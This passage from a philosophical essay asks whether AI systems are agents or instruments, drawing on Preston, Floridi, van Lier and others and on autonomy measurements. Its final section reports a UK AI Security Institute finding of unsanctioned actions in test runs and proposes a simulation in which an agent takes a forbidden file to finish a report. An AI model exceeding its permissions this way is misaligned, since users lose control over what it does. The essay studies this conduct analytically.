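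The computer scientist William Rapaport replies that pocket calculators can't count key presses. But he thinks Cal does connect the numerals on its buttons and display with internal states that serve as numbers, though it doesn't understand arithmetic. It doesn't know what adding is, and it can't set itself a problem or interpret the answer. Rapaport concludes that Cal thinks only in the minimal sense of having one mental ability. Hauser answers that the difference is one of degree, not meaning. A glass holds much less water than Lake Michigan, but both contain water in the same sense.

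Rapaport also considers whether the user calculates, rather than the device. This might be true of an abacus, which does nothing until someone moves the beads. But a person who worked through Cal's procedure by hand would be calculating, so Rapaport thinks Cal calculates when it runs the procedure. He then imagines simpler and simpler calculators, including one that can add only 2 and 3, and a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He suspects that the boundary lies between devices that run a procedure and mere texts, but isn't sure.

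Rapaport's argument is a good reply to the claim that no calculating takes place. Still, a thing can carry out an activity without being an agent. A stomach literally digests food, but nobody thinks it acts. "Calculate" may be like "digest" in this respect, in which case Cal calculates and is still only an instrument.

Machines can also now meet the demand for a causal connection more easily. When a booking agent writes "8:58", the time comes from a live timetable, and the agent's next output can reserve a seat on that train. Some models also receive images from cameras. Barandiaran and Almendros still classify the intentionality of language models as derived, but they add that a model's outputs can shape its later ones. Suppose the agent writes "must arrive before noon" in its notes and then rejects the 10:58. Whereas a thermometer's reading guides only the nurse, the note has guided the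 system that wrote it.

Dretske also required that symbols be relevant to the system itself. If this means that they must affect its survival, his objection depends on the arguments about self-maintenance. If it means that they must help the system achieve its goals, a machine trained by rewards might qualify. Dretske's view that action requires learning from consequences seems to favour the second reading, so his argument is stronger against the computers of the 1980s than against machines in general.

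### Acting on someone else's behalf

Jaeger allows that algorithms may have purposes and some autonomy, but he insists that they can act only for a real agent. He quotes the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which defines a software agent as a program that performs actions continuously and autonomously on behalf of an individual or organisation. He stresses the words "on behalf of", which he takes to mean that the real agent is the person who supplied the instructions and objectives. He would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

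Employees also act on someone else's behalf. An estate agent sells a house for its owner, at a price the owner set. The sale is the owner's, but the estate agent shows buyers round and decides which to telephone first. Doing something on another person's behalf is normally a way of acting, so the fact that a machine works on someone's behalf does not by itself show that it doesn't act.

Jaeger could reply that the estate agent has taken on the task for reasons of her own, such as her commission, and that she could refuse it. He does say that organisms can refuse to act. But this reply relies on his claim that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, and the fact that somebody else assigned the task neither strengthens nor weakens that claim.

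Computers can do things that nobody deliberately programmed, although people often say that they can only do what we tell them. Rapaport notes that on many calculators you can raise a number to a power by pressing the multiplication key and then pressing "=" repeatedly. This follows from the program, but nobody deliberately put it there, and the instructions often don't mention it. An employee who gets a customer home after a cancelled train is a more interesting case, because the steps she was not told to take serve the purpose she was given. Language-model agents can also take such steps, so "only what we tell them" describes their behaviour poorly unless telling someone the aim counts as telling them every step.

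### Octopus arms and scaffolds

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, agrees that AI systems are unlike ordinary tools but compares them to the arms of an octopus. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When the animal fetches food, nerves in the arm, not the brain, determine where it bends. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. He argues that the arm meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an agent, because it interacts with its surroundings, behaves partly independently of the brain, and adapts its movements.

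Yet we say that the octopus fetches the food. If a severed arm grasped some food and bent in exactly the same way, we couldn't tell whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or twitching, because there would be no mouth to bring it to. Figà-Talamanca says the arm lacks "functional unity", which requires a single system to both generate and pursue its goals. The octopus's brain lacks it too, and only the whole animal is an agent. Similarly, he thinks the software in a self-driving car merely processes information about routes, and we can call this driving only because a person decided where to go.

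But a taxi driver also goes where the passenger decides, and is still the one driving. Figà-Talamanca considers a similar objection about sailors, whose work makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He answers that we can see a single sailor's work as purposeful even in isolation, whereas a compass needle's movement has no purpose apart from the person using it.

By this test, a language-model agent is closer to the sailor. Someone who knew nothing about the user could read the log of the train booking, with its search, two rejected trains, failed purchase and question about paying more, and work out that the system was trying to get a cheap seat on a train arriving before noon. The log is not ambiguous in the way the severed arm's movement is. Figà-Talamanca would still say that the goal came from the user, but the taxi driver's destination also came from someone else, the passenger.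 Figà-Talamanca accepts that a future system, or several systems designed to work together, could have functional unity.

Figà-Talamanca calls AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds" rather than agents. A scaffold is something in our surroundings that helps us think or act, as paper helps with long division. AI systems are responsive because they change what they do without further instructions. They are contested because it can be unclear how far the user controls them and whom they serve. A social media site's recommender system, for example, shows people posts they may like while collecting information about them for the company. A travel firm's AI booking agent might look for the cheapest train or the one that pays the firm the most commission.

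Users have good reason to want to know which. But he also says that a scaffold can be a person, such as a pupil's tutor, so being a scaffold doesn't rule out being an agent. Divided loyalties don't rule it out either, since an estate agent can have them.

### Support that becomes part of the activity

Preston distinguishes what people do from what machines do in their place, but much work with computers is harder to divide this way. Brey (2008), in *Extending Minds and Simulating Worlds*, describes three ways a device can relate to a human capacity. A car replaces the legs as a means of transport. Clothes supplement the skin in keeping the body warm. A telescope enhances the eye by forming a unit with it that can see what neither could alone. He thinks computers play all three roles. When a writer uses a spelling checker, the software finds possible mistakes and the writer decides which to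 correct. When this cooperation is closest, he says, the person and the computer form a single "hybrid cognitive system".

Barandiaran and Almendros call what a machine does an "operation", which we define from outside by what it achieves, and what an agent does an "action", which the agent defines by its own goals. A "task" is anything we can describe either way. Booking a train is a task, and on their view it is an action when a clerk does it and an operation when software does it. They can therefore say that the software did the task while agreeing with Preston that it did not act.

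They also distinguish several ways in which a language model can add to a person's agency.

| Form of agency | What the technology contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | It carries out a request that states an aim and not the steps | A summary in French that a five-year-old can understand |
| Extended | It stores or holds material that the person works with | A notebook, or a draft on a screen |
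| Midtended | It proposes the next step while the person is still working out what to do | Text suggestions that adapt to the writer's style |

Barandiaran and Almendros coined the word "midtended" for something between an intention formed inside the head and an activity extended into outside objects. Suppose a man is writing to a friend whose mother has died. He types "I keep thinking of", and the software suggests "how she laughed at her own jokes". He hadn't thought of that, but it is true, so he keeps it. Barandiaran and Almendros say that such text can feel like the writer's own although he didn't write it. They think this goes beyond any earlier tool because the suggestion appears while he is still forming the thought.

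The writer plainly acts when he accepts the software's phrase and sends the letter. It is harder to say who found the phrase, because the software neither fully replaced his search for words nor merely stored words he had already found. But the same suggestion could have come from a friend, who is an agent, or from a book of model letters, which is not. So midtended agency shows how closely a person's activity can mix with another contribution, without settling whether the contributor is an agent.

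A person can also be the instrument. Barandiaran and Almendros note that apps already direct the work of drivers and couriers, and they expect people to get more of their orders from language models. A courier who follows an app from door to door isn't using it the way he uses his bicycle. We could call the app the company's instrument for directing him, but he would still be carrying out steps that software selected.

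### Agency without intelligence

Preston thinks machines neither think nor act. Floridi agrees that they don't think, but he accepts that they act. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) says that language models do statistically, from the form of texts, what people do by understanding what texts mean. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, summarises his conclusion that AI systems now solve problems and affect the world without understanding or intention, although we had always assumed that acting intelligently requires being intelligent. He suggests that we ask what kind of agents they are instead of whether they really think.

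van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that this overlooks the user. In 2023, when she was writing, a chatbot produced a useful text only if someone wrote a suitable prompt, checked the result and asked for corrections. She concludes that the user and the model produced the text together. Following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, she describes the pair as a collaborative agent in which the human supervises and the machine is a dependent part. This agent isn't free of intelligence, because one of its parts is a person who understands the text.

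Van Lier also thinks Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. Floridi and Sanders begin by defining an agent as anything that initiates a change in its environment, and they admit that this doesn't distinguish a man from an earthquake. Her criticism is a little unfair to their account as a whole, since they go on to require adaptability, and an earthquake does not learn. Van Lier would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. Her test case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on a robotic platform. She leaves open whether this is real autonomy or a scientific routine that has become automatic from beginning to end.

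Her objection to Floridi works well for a conversation in which the user corrects every reply, but less well for a task that someone assigns in the evening and finds finished in the morning. If the system meets an unexpected error overnight and finds a way round it, the user's intelligence helped to set the task but played no part in dealing with the error. We could still credit the result to the pair, as we credit a company with what its night staff do. But if a member of the night staff fixes the boiler, it remains true that the worker fixed it, even if we also say that the company did.

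### What unattended work can show

How much language-model agents can do without help can partly be measured. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

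The 16 hours are a person's working time, and the model may need much less. The figure therefore measures how much human activity a machine can replace, as Preston would expect a replacing-technology to do. A calculator can replace weeks of arithmetic, and a washing machine runs for hours with nobody watching. What happens during the task matters more for agency. Long tasks usually involve unplanned setbacks, and a system that finishes such tasks must have some way of changing course. That is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, though a high score alone doesn't show how the system managed it.

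Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is a category on the company's own scale and includes work that people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the figure is roughly right, the human share of van Lier's collaborative agent has shrunk in that work, but people are still involved.

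In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Counting only the successes would therefore overestimate the system's independence.

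How often something needs help doesn't show whether it acts. A human intern needs help several times a day, but her work still consists of actions. A washing machine can run a whole cycle without help, and that doesn't make it an agent. These figures are useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system, and they count against the idea that a person is guiding the machine at every step. They can't show whether the machine has goals of its own, because a system could work alone for a year on an aim that somebody else gave it.

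### Doing what nobody asked for

Unrequested actions seem to be better evidence that machines are more than instruments, since an instrument is supposed to do only what its user makes it do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. This rate depends heavily on the test situation, so it is not an estimate of how often systems would overstep their instructions in ordinary use.

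Such cases are awkward for the view that the agent is always the human and the model together. On van Lier's account, the human is the only intelligent member of that pair, yet the pair would have done something the human had not asked for and might have forbidden. It is more natural to say that the model did it. When a clerk goes beyond her manager's instructions, we say that she did so, not that she and her manager did so together.

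Preston could answer that tools also do things nobody wants. A chainsaw can kick back and injure the person holding it, and we call that an accident, not the chainsaw's action. So a step that nobody asked for is an action only if it serves some aim. A chainsaw kicks back whether or not this achieves anything, whereas a system may exceed its permissions because the permitted way of finishing its task has failed.

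We can test this in a harmless simulation by varying whether a forbidden step helps the agent. Suppose an agent has to produce a report and can take a file it has no permission to use. In some runs the file contains what the report needs, and in others the agent has already learned that the file is empty. An agent that takes the file equally often in both cases may be following a habit or malfunctioning. If it takes the file only when the file would help, it is pursuing the report by means that its user ruled out, which a hammer can't do. The report is still the user's goal, though, and the experiment wouldn't show whether finishing it matters to the agent.
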